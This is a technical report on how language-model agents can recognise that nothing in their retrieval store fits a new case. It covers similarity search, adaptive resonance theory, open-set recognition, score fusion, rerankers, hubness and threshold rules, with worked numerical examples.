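# Novelty detection in language-model agents: recognising when nothing stored fits

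## What it means for nothing in an agent's store to fit

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that a case falls outside what a system can already handle. The problem is old in statistics and machine learning. It takes a particular form in language-model agents, because an agent with a new task first searches its documents, its notes on earlier tasks or its tools, and then works from whatever the search returns. The search usually returns something, but the result may not be a useful guide to the task.

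### Agents, stores and entries

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps: it reads the state of its task, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses again. The model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so developers attach a store in which it can look things up. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write one step of such an agent as

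$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole store, $m_t$ is the part of it that the search picks out, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the standing instructions. The model $\pi_\theta$ chooses the action $a_t$ from $o_t$, $m_t$ and $\mathcal{I}$. It receives only $m_t$ from the store, usually as text in its prompt, so a bad pick becomes an input to the decision.

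Each item in the store is an entry: a passage from a manual, a record of a past task, a lesson, a skill (a stored procedure, often in code) or the description of a tool. *ENGRAM* (2025), a memory system for conversational agents, keeps events, facts and instructions in separate stores. But according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), skills, facts and past episodes are often the same kind of text object, with only a tag to tell them apart. This matters because the three fail in different ways. A fact may be false, while a repair procedure may work under some conditions and do damage under others.

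### How the search works

Most of the systems in this report find entries by comparing meanings as numbers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, and it gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which the experiments in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) use, produces 384 numbers per text. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

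$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

where $q$ is the embedding of the query and $m$ that of an entry. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For two toy embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity is 0.96. Some systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, as in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), and then the division drops out.

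*CALMem* (2026), a memory layer for chat assistants, has the lookup in its plainest form. The system embeds the query, computes its cosine similarity with every stored embedding, sorts the results and returns the five highest. This is top-k retrieval with k = 5, and the number used for the ranking is the match score. The formula in *ENGRAM* is

$$R(q) = \mathrm{TopK}\{\,\mathrm{score}(q,m) \mid m \in \mathcal{M}\,\}$$

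If the store holds at least k entries, this formula always returns k of them, even when none fits. Some designers therefore set a minimum score. *CALMem* drops entries that score below 0.4, and *Causal Memory Policy* sets its minimum at 0.3. A minimum makes an empty result possible, but it helps only where bad matches also score low.

### Two faults, one log

*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes a coding agent on a working Python project that used SQLite, a database stored in a single file. Two different faults produced almost identical logs. In one, an old connection kept the database locked, and the fix was to release that connection. In the other, a migration was stale, meaning the database had fallen behind the script that keeps its tables in line with the code, and the fix was to run the migration again.

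Suppose the store holds a good entry on the locked database but nothing on migrations, and the agent encounters the stale migration. When it searches the store with the log, the locked-database entry comes first and scores above any sensible threshold. The entry is accurate and concerns the right project and file, but it does not apply to this case. In the sessions that Iscan recounts, the agent would recognise a familiar-looking error, confidently apply the stored fix and make things worse.

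In another of these pairs, a wrong virtual environment (the set of packages that a project runs with) and a wrong search path for Python modules both produced the same "module not found" error and pointed to the same file. Researchers call a test case a hard negative when it closely resembles a stored entry but needs a different action. The problem also occurs outside debugging. *GraSP* (2026), a system that assembles stored skills into plans, starts from the observation that matching task descriptions to skill names often picks skills that are on topic but wrong for the current state. Iscan's remedy is a controller that decides whether to pass a retrieved memory to the agent.

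### Novel relative to a store and a task

A case $x$ is novel, for a store $S$ and a task $T$, when no entry in $S$ is a sound guide to doing $T$ in case $x$, regardless of how similar any entry looks. The agent cannot observe soundness directly, so it must rely on match scores and whatever else it can check. A false match occurs when the agent uses an entry that does not fit.

This definition adapts a more general one. In the framework of Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a state of the world $\check{w}$ is novel when

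$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_T(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

that is, when even the most similar state in the agent's experience $E_t$ differs from it by more than a threshold $\delta$. The dissimilarity $D_T$ depends on the task. Their experience $E_t$ covers everything that the agent has met, remembered or not. For an agent with a store the natural reference is narrower. An agent that repaired a stale migration last month and kept no record of it faces a novel case today. (Novelty in the environment itself, which *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines without reference to any one agent's experience, is a different matter again.)

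Whether a change in circumstances makes old experience useless depends on the task. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole did not harm an agent that was optimal for the old settings, even though its internal model was now wrong, but a steady sideways force on the cart did. Similarly, a locked database on another machine, in another project, is not a novel case if releasing the connection still fixes it.

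In their framework, a novelty is imperceptible when the world differs from past experience but the agent's observations do not, so the agent cannot react directly to the difference. This is the problem with the two logs. The stale migration is imperceptible from the log alone, but becomes perceptible once the agent checks which version the database tables are at. How much of a novel case an agent can detect therefore depends partly on what it checks before it searches.

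### Five kinds of misfit

An entry can fail to fit in quite different ways. Take the stale migration as the case at hand:

- **Off topic.** The store holds only notes on styling web pages. One of them is still the nearest entry, and top-k retrieval returns it.
- **On topic but lacking the needed fact.** An entry explains what migrations are and why the project uses them, but leaves out the command. Every sentence in it is true, and the agent still cannot act on it.
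- **Same symptoms, different cause.** This is the locked-database entry. Reading it more closely does not help much, since its description of the log is correct. The evidence that would rule it out lies in the state of the database.
- **Once valid but outdated.** The entry gives the right command for a migration tool that the project has since replaced. As Luo and colleagues point out, outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign and can still look highly relevant in its embedding.
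- **Wrong from the start.** The agent once recorded a "fix" after the error went away for some other reason. Luo and colleagues describe raw records of past tasks as inevitably contaminated with hallucinations, errors of logic and attempts that did nothing.

When a stored entry is outdated or was wrong from the start, the agent may well have met the same fault before. The case is novel only in that the store holds no reliable guidance for it. These two kinds of entry are also the hardest to detect by comparing texts, because the entry may describe the present situation exactly. To detect them, an agent needs a date, a record of outcomes or a fresh test.

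### Anomalies, unusual inputs and uncertainty

Researchers use several related terms, some of them interchangeably. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey, distinguishes three of them with an example. If horses are the normal class, a zebra is an anomaly, a new breed of horse is a novelty, and an improbable specimen of horse is an outlier. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds that anomaly detection tends to treat the odd sample as an error or a fraud, while novelty detection keeps it as material to learn from. An agent's novel case is closer to the new breed, since it is usually an ordinary, well-formed request that the store does not cover.

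An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for European roads, and use the term as an umbrella for all the others. An agent has two reference sets, its language model's training data and its store, and an input can fit one without fitting the other. The training data probably included thousands of SQLite errors, so the stale migration is not unusual for the model, but the store may still have no entry for it. A log can also be in a format that was rare in the training data when someone has already written exactly the right note for it in the store.

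General uncertainty also differs from novelty. A model can hesitate between two familiar answers, or be confident about something it has never met. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, states that "uncertain is not unknown". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the picture has features that happen to separate them. Both cases can occur in retrieval. Two entries may tie for first place and prescribe the same correct cure, which is uncertainty without novelty. Or one entry may score far above the rest and still be wrong.

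### An older answer: test the best match before accepting it

Adaptive resonance theory, which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976 as a theory of human cognition, addresses the case where nothing stored fits. It led to a family of neural networks that sort inputs into categories as they arrive. Earlier methods had a fixed number of categories. Their weakness, according to the UMBC lecture notes *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, was that some category always won, no matter how far the input was from it. Top-k retrieval with k = 1 behaves the same way.

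The theory's remedy is to separate choosing a category from accepting it. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe the choice as making a hypothesis and the comparison that follows as testing it. The loop, as Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, set it out, runs as follows:

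1. Compute an activation for every category and pick the highest.
2. Compute a match value between the input and the chosen category.
3. Compare the match with a threshold, the vigilance parameter $\rho$. If the match reaches it, accept the category and adjust it to the input.
4. If not, switch that category off for this input and go back to the remaining ones.
5. If no category passes, create a new one from the input.

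ART 1, the version for inputs made of zeros and ones, uses these two formulas:

$$T_j = \frac{L}{L-1+|w_j|}\,|x \cap w_j|, \qquad M_j = \frac{|x \cap w_j|}{|x|}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_j$ is the stored pattern of category $j$, the bars count 1s, $x \cap w_j$ keeps only the 1s that $x$ and $w_j$ have in common, and $L$ is a constant above 1. The activation $T_j$ is higher for compact patterns that overlap with the input. The match $M_j$ is the share of the input's features that the category accounts for.

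For an invented example, describe a fault by eight yes-or-no features, in this order: SQLite error in the log, failed write, error raised in the storage module, another connection open, disk full, tables older than the code, missing module, network timeout. The stale migration is then 11100100. The network already has a category for the locked database and one for a full disk. It also keeps one unused category, which starts out as all ones. With $L = 2$:

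| Category | Pattern | Shared features | Activation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked database | 11110000 | 3 | 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Full disk | 01101000 | 2 | 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Unused | 11111111 | 4 | 4 × 0.22 = 0.89 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

With vigilance set at 0.8, the network first tries the locked-database category, which has the highest activation, but rejects it because its match is only 0.75. It tries the full-disk category next, and that fails too. The network then selects the unused category, which matches any input perfectly, and stores the pattern 11100100 there. The unused category serves as a built-in "none of the above", so an agent should raise a no-match flag when it is selected.

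At a vigilance of 0.7, however, the locked database passes, and the network then learns by keeping only the features that the input and the category share. The pattern shrinks to 11100000, losing the open connection, which was the one feature that identified a locked database. One category now covers both faults, so the false match has damaged the store as well as the decision. But Carpenter and Grossberg note that at very high vigilance the network stops generalising and simply stores individual examples. Brito da Silva and colleagues admit that vigilance is difficult to choose, and that the method replaces the problem of choosing the number of categories with the problem of choosing the vigilance.

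No vigilance setting helps if the description lacks the features that distinguish two cases. If it includes only the first three features, which are all that the log contains, the locked database and the stale migration are both 111. The match is then 3/3, and the test passes at any vigilance.

ART 2-A, a later version for real-valued inputs, uses the activation as the match value, which is essentially a cosine similarity when inputs are scaled to a standard length. Present-day agents that set a floor on cosine scores, as in *CALMem*, apply much the same test. They lack the separate match function of ART 1, which checks how much of the new case an entry accounts for.

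### Open-set recognition

In machine learning, the same problem is called open-set recognition. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data, even when none fits. Walter Scheirer and three co-authors formalised open-set recognition in a July 2013 paper, whose abstract appears on *Open Vision*, a project page at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. In their setting, knowledge of the world is incomplete during training, and unknown classes can appear during testing. According to Yang and colleagues, the system must classify the known classes accurately and detect the unknown ones. An academic version of the problem trains a system on six of the ten handwritten digits and tests it on all ten.

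A classifier that answers "unknown" whenever its highest class probability falls below a threshold still assigns some unfamiliar inputs to known classes. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that a conventional classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among the classes it knows. Each class's region therefore extends without limit, and an input far from all the training data can still fall deep inside one and receive a high probability.

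Recognising that nothing fits is harder for an agent than for a digit classifier, which has ten distinct classes. Entries in an agent's store overlap, their number changes whenever the agent writes something down, and whether one of them fits can depend on a detail that appears in neither the query nor the entry.

### Counting the errors

A novelty detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a case that the store covers, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a novel case, which is a miss. Terminology varies between papers. Iscan uses "false positive" for a memory that the agent wrongly used, which is a miss by these definitions.

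A test from the same paper shows why both numbers are necessary. It had 56 cases, and under a cautious setting the controller declined to use memory in every one. Iscan reports that 57.1% of these refusals were correct and 42.9% wrong, which gives the following counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel cases (32) | 32 | 0 misses |
| Covered cases (24) | 24 false alarms | 0 |

The miss rate is 0% and the false-alarm rate is 100%. With this setting the agent would never be misled by its memory and would never get any use out of it. (The test was small and scripted, with no live language model, so it illustrates the trade-off better than it measures it.)

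Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, so the counts depend on the cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots the share of novel cases caught against the share of covered cases wrongly flagged, and the area under it equals the probability that a random novel case gets a higher novelty score than a random covered one. Suppose three novel cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three covered cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The novel case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every novel case scores higher than every covered one. Even a detector with an AUROC of 1 can make bad decisions, because it would still produce the table above if someone set its cut-off low enough.

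An AUROC near 0.5 is worse, because changing the cut-off can't fix it. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs with a detector based on distance from the training data. The detector's AUROC was 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented dogs as similar to cats. A novelty detector has the same problem if its embedding model places the two SQLite logs close together.

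## Why similarity search returns a poor match without warning

Similarity search produces k results for every query, including queries that nothing in the store can answer, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. It has no equivalent of the miss that a web cache reports. A web cache stores pages under their exact addresses, so when a browser requests an address that the cache does not hold, the cache reports a miss and the browser goes to the original site.

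An exact lookup fails when no key equals the query, but similarity search ranks entries by score, so it can return a top entry from any non-empty store, even if that entry is a poor match. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting problem for a shared retrieval service that supplies agents with passages from websites. The service must detect when to fetch new content. Without a signal that its stored passages don't cover a query, it either returns incomplete evidence as if it were complete or repeats the external search every time.

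*CALMem* uses a plain lookup. A fuller pipeline runs two searches, merges their results, reorders the merged list with a slower model and pastes the top few entries into the prompt. The raw search scores carry some information about how well each entry fits, but most of it is lost by the time the entries reach the prompt.

### Correct order without a correct level

Developers mostly train and test search systems on order: relevant entries should score above irrelevant ones. Write $A_{ij} = 1$ if entry $j$ is relevant to query $i$ and 0 if it is not, and let $B_{ij}$ be the score. In an appendix, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, state the requirement as

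$$A_{ij} > A_{ik} \;\Rightarrow\; B_{ij} > B_{ik}$$

For a novel case, every $A_{ij}$ is 0, so there is no pair to rank and any scores satisfy the condition. A search system could rank perfectly on every query and still give its highest scores to queries that the store does not cover.

Correct order guarantees that each query has some cut-off between its relevant and irrelevant entries, but finding it requires knowing which entries are relevant. A no-match flag needs one cut-off that works for all queries, including those with nothing relevant. Weller and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of queries, a shared cut-off takes at most one more embedding dimension than correct order does, so a lack of dimensions is not the main obstacle. Training for order alone does not require novel queries to score lower than other queries.

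### Merging two lists

Many systems combine embedding search with keyword search, usually BM25, a formula that scores an entry by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit and cosines stop at 1, so adding them directly makes little sense. One common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*:

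$$\mathrm{RRF}(e) = \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{60 + r(e)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of ranked lists and $r(e)$ is the position of entry $e$ in list $r$. Cormack and colleagues fixed the constant at 60 in a pilot experiment and found that the exact value mattered little. They consider ignoring the original scores an advantage of the method. For ranking it probably is, because in their tests the merged list beat the best single system by about 4% to 5% on average.

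The same property is a problem for detecting a novel case. An entry that ranks first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033, whether or not it fits. An entry that ranks tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029. If the minimum merged score were 0.03, an entry that ranked sixth or better in both lists would always pass, whatever the query.

The merged score still reflects whether the two searches agree. An entry ranked first by keywords and 200th by embedding gets only about 0.020. This might help with off-topic matches, but not with the stale migration, because the locked-database entry resembles that log in both wording and meaning and would probably rank first in both searches.

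The main alternative is to rescale each set of scores and take a weighted sum. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, describe min-max scaling as the standard choice:

$$\phi(s) = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the candidates for this one query. The best candidate therefore gets 1 for every query. Take two invented queries with three candidates each:

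| | Query with a good entry | Query with none |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarities | 0.82, 0.55, 0.41 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 |
| After min-max scaling | 1, 0.34, 0 | 1, 0.50, 0 |
| After standardising (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) | 1.33, −0.25, −1.08 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Share of the RRF score | 1/61, 1/62, 1/63 | 1/61, 1/62, 1/63 |

The cosines separate the two queries easily, but none of the processed scores do. If the entry with the highest cosine also leads the keyword list, its weighted sum after min-max scaling is 1 for any choice of weights. Bruch and colleagues prefer a variant that scales from the lowest possible score, −1 for a cosine, instead of the lowest retrieved score, but the best candidate still gets 1.

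They also explain why the choice of scaling hardly affects ranking. Subtracting a constant from all of a query's scores, or dividing them by a positive one, leaves their order unchanged, so a different weight can make up for a different scaling. Their experiments measure the quality of the order, which scaling does not reduce. However, the constant that min-max scaling subtracts helps distinguish a novel query from a covered one, so an agent that needs a no-match flag should keep the raw scores and test them before the merge.

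### Reranking, and what reaches the prompt

A reranker is a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate and reorders the list. It can distinguish texts that an embedding model confuses, so the order usually improves. However, the top result is only the best of the candidates the reranker received, and it may still be a poor match.

The way developers train rerankers shows why. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, train theirs partly with a listwise loss, which converts the raw outputs $z_d$ for one query's candidates into shares that add up to 1:

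$$p_d = \frac{\exp(z_d/\tau)}{\sum_{d'} \exp(z_{d'}/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the shares favour the top candidate. Adding the same amount to every $z$ leaves the shares unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. With $\tau = 1$, for example, outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give shares of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and so do outputs of −3, −6 and −7. The listwise loss is therefore the same for both lists, even though the logistic function would give the best candidate a probability of 0.98 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

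Liu and colleagues train their system on groups of one supporting document and several misleading ones. They skip queries for which they find no supporting document, so they never compute the ranking loss on a list where nothing fits. They add a separate objective for absolute confidence, which a reranker trained only on order lacks, and the system declines to answer when its best score is below a threshold.

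The query can also cause a false match. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours. The closest texts are likely to include pseudoscientific pages that share the question's false premise. An agent can also put a false premise in its own query. If it has misdiagnosed the stale migration and searches for "how to release an SQLite lock", the locked-database entry matches the query very well.

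The last loss of information happens when the system builds the prompt. In its experiments, *HypRAG* (2026) uses a template that lists the retrieved documents in order of score, under an instruction to answer from this context, but leaves out the scores. Whether the top score was 0.82 or 0.31, a language model given this prompt has to judge the fit from the text alone.

### Raw scores on different scales

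Keeping the raw scores solves only part of the problem, because they are hard to interpret. Trained models place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a clearly positive score. If embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0, with typical deviations of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 384 dimensions, that is about 0.05, so a score of 0.3 would be strong evidence of a connection.

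How positive the cosine scores are depends on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher.

| Model | Agreement with the human order (rank correlation) | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more | Of those, pairs that people also rate 0.8 or more |
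|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

E5-base ranks sentence pairs most like people do, but the level of its scores is nearly the least informative among the models. The models' scores also differ most for sentences that people judged unrelated, which is where a novelty detector requires consistent scores. For those pairs, two models' scores differed by 0.332 on average, compared with 0.080 for near-paraphrases. These figures come from pairs of sentences, not queries and stored entries, so the exact values won't carry over to an agent's store.

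The same thing happens with code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each embedding model and reports a 1.73-fold spread between models. A single threshold would accept too many false candidates with some models and reject too many true ones with others. A developer who upgrades the embedding model but keeps the old minimum score can disable the no-match test without seeing an error message. In Tacheny's data, a minimum of 0.8 that accepted 17.5% of pairs with all-mpnet would accept 84.5% after a switch to gte-base.

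The minimum scores in *CALMem* and *Causal Memory Policy* therefore mean little without the name of the embedding model. The same is true of the 0.8 that Tacheny cites as typical of semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one.

A more basic doubt about cosine similarity is that training may not determine it. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models like those that recommend films. These models learn one embedding per user and one per item, and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will like the item. One common way of training them fixes the dot products but not the cosines. Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (1, 1). The dot products are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the items is 0. If the first number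 of each item is doubled and the user's first number is halved, the dot products are still 2 and 0, so the model makes the same predictions. But the items are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine between them is 0.6.

Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models, but they expect similar problems in deep ones. One remedy they suggest is training directly on cosine similarity. In practice, text embeddings ordered pairs sensibly in Tacheny's tests, with rank correlations above 0.8. The doubt is mainly about whether a single cosine value measures how similar two items are.

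### Entries that match almost anything

Some entries turn up in the results for many unrelated queries. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points, which they call its k-occurrences. These counts become more lopsided as the number of dimensions grows, and a few points, the hubs, collect a large share, as they had already reported in *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data* (2009). *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) also finds that the imbalance grows with dimension, and warns that hubs can bring spurious context into retrieval-augmented generation.

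A simplified model shows how crowding produces hubs. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and mixes a direction $m$ that all texts share with a direction $u$ of its own:

$$v = \sqrt{c}\,m + \sqrt{1-c}\,u$$

If the individual directions of two unrelated texts are at right angles, the cosine between the texts is $\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$. Two unrelated ordinary texts, each with $c = 0.3$, therefore score 0.30. A bland entry with $c = 0.6$ scores $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.6}$, about 0.42, against every ordinary query. A real match, which might score 0.7, outranks it. Hubs like this entry do the most harm in novel cases, because when the store holds no real match, the hub ranks first, far enough above the rest that it could pass for one.

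*HypRAG* measured hubness on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages, with 6,980 queries and ten results each. That makes 69,800 places to fill. If each place went to a random passage, about 50% of the passages would never appear. With a conventional model that averages the embeddings of all the words, 74.3% never appeared. With a different model, which places its embeddings in a curved (hyperbolic) space and represents each text by a single summary token, the figure was 97.45%, so about 2,550 passages filled all the places and each appeared 27 times on average. (Even a perfect search would not spread its results evenly, because the queries don't cover all the passages equally.)

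The paper also describes a question about a television's voice assistant, for which GTE, an established embedding model, returned generic text about picture quality. It reports that GTE did this for every query in that dataset. A failure on every query may be due as much to the set-up as to embedding geometry.

Hubness differs between embedding models. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) compared several models on short descriptions of piano performances and found clear hubness in most of them but little in BGE. The study also used a correction that rescales distances according to how close each point is to everything else. For the model ADA, with four neighbours per text, 25% of the places in the neighbour lists would have to be reassigned for every text to appear equally often. The correction reduced this to 21%.

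### The effect of store size

Even without hubs, the best of many unrelated entries looks better as the store grows. Suppose that unrelated entries score independently, following a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.08. For a novel case, the highest of $n$ scores is then the highest of $n$ random draws, and the chance that at least one of them exceeds a minimum $t$ is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - 0.30}{0.08}\right)^{n}$$

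where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Entries in the store | Average best score | Chance that some entry exceeds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 59% |
| 100,000 | 0.65 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | practically 100% |

A minimum similarity score of 0.6 that works well for an agent with 1,000 stored entries fails in most novel cases at 10,000. The search raises no error as the store grows, and the agent accepts a poor match more and more often.

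This is an idealisation. Real entries are not independent. An agent that records the same fault fifty times adds far fewer than fifty independent chances of a high score, which slows the rise. But an agent that works on one project fills its store with entries that share vocabulary, which raises the average score of entries that don't apply. The real distribution may also have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. Weller and colleagues cite an experimental result in the same direction from Reimers and Gurevych (2020), who found that embeddings with fewer dimensions produce more false positives, especially in large collections.

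### When the right entry exists but does not come back

In a large store, similarity search can also miss an entry that does fit. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) models the chance that the right entry is the nearest one as roughly $\exp(-M\rho V)$, where $\rho$ is the density of entries around it, $V$ is the volume the search covers and $M$ is an additional crowding factor. The product $M\rho V$ can be read as the expected number of competing entries in that volume. The right entry comes first 37% of the time when one competitor is expected and 5% of the time when three are.

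Weller and colleagues prove a stricter limit. Suppose a search must be able to return every possible set of $k$ entries out of $n$, given a suitable query, with each chosen entry scoring at least $2\gamma$ above every other. Then the number of dimensions must satisfy

$$d \geq \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

For a million entries, $k = 100$ and a gap of 0.2, the bound is 425 dimensions, more than the 384 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Few agents need every combination, so the bound alone does not show that an ordinary search will fail.

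The LIMIT test set has 50,000 short texts about what people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X", each with exactly two correct texts. The best of the embedding models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, placed only 18.9% of the correct texts in its top 100 results. BM25 placed 85.7% in its top two. The questions themselves are easy, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly on a version with just 46 texts, all of which it read at once.

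A poor set of results can therefore mean that the store has nothing suitable, or that the search missed a suitable item. Before treating a case as novel, an agent can also run a keyword search, which takes little compute but depends on the query and the stored text sharing words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46 texts with synonyms, the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, while that of the embedding model Qwen3 fell by 38.9%.

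## Setting a cut-off on match scores

Detecting a novel case takes the least compute when the detector calculates one number per query and compares it with a cut-off. The number can come from the match scores or from the position of the query's embedding relative to other embeddings, and calculating it requires no further call to a language model. These detectors catch many off-topic matches but few hard negatives such as the stale migration.

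### Rules for a list of scores

Let $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_k$ be the raw cosine similarities of the top k entries. The simplest rule raises the no-match flag when $s_1$ falls below a threshold $t$. Another looks at the gap $s_1 - s_2$ and flags a small one, on the theory that the right entry should stand out from the rest. Entropy extends this idea to the whole list. It first turns the scores into shares $p_i$ with the same formula as the listwise loss for rerankers, including its temperature $\tau$, and then measures how even the shares are:

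$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is close to 0 when one entry takes nearly the whole share and equals $\ln k$ when all k entries tie, so a high value counts as a sign of novelty. Here are four invented queries with three candidates each and $\tau = 0.1$:

| Query | Scores | Best score | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry fits | 0.82, 0.55, 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Nothing fits | 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
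| Two entries fit equally well | 0.82, 0.81, 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Nothing fits, but one bland entry is near everything | 0.58, 0.31, 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

All three rules separate the first two queries. The gap rule wrongly flags the third query as novel because the agent has recorded the same fix twice. It also fails to flag the fourth, whose scores are each 0.24 lower than the first query's. Gap and entropy depend only on differences between scores, so they can't distinguish high scores from low ones that are spaced the same way. This also makes them less sensitive to an embedding model that scores everything high. They are better suited to deciding whether the agent must choose between rival entries than whether any entry fits.

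A threshold of 0.7 on the best score gets all four right. But as Tacheny's comparison showed, the same threshold means something different with another embedding model, and unrelated entries reach higher scores as the store grows.

### Distance and density

For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is $2(1 - \cos)$, so a cosine of 0.82 is a distance of 0.60. A threshold on the distance to the nearest entry is therefore the best-score rule in other units. The distance to the k-th nearest entry carries different information:

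$$d_k(q) = \lVert q - m_{(k)} \rVert$$

With k = 5, a query counts as familiar only if five entries lie nearby, so one bland entry can't make it look covered. But many agents keep only one note per problem. If the store holds one accurate note on stale migrations and nothing else close to it, the detector flags a query about them as novel even though the store covers it.

The Mahalanobis distance compares the query with a whole cloud of familiar ones. The developer takes embeddings of queries that the store is known to cover, computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction), and scores a new embedding $z$ by

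$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A two-dimensional cloud of familiar queries might be centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The second point is more unusual because familiar queries vary little in that direction. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tried both distances on embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC was 0.733 with ordinary distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance.

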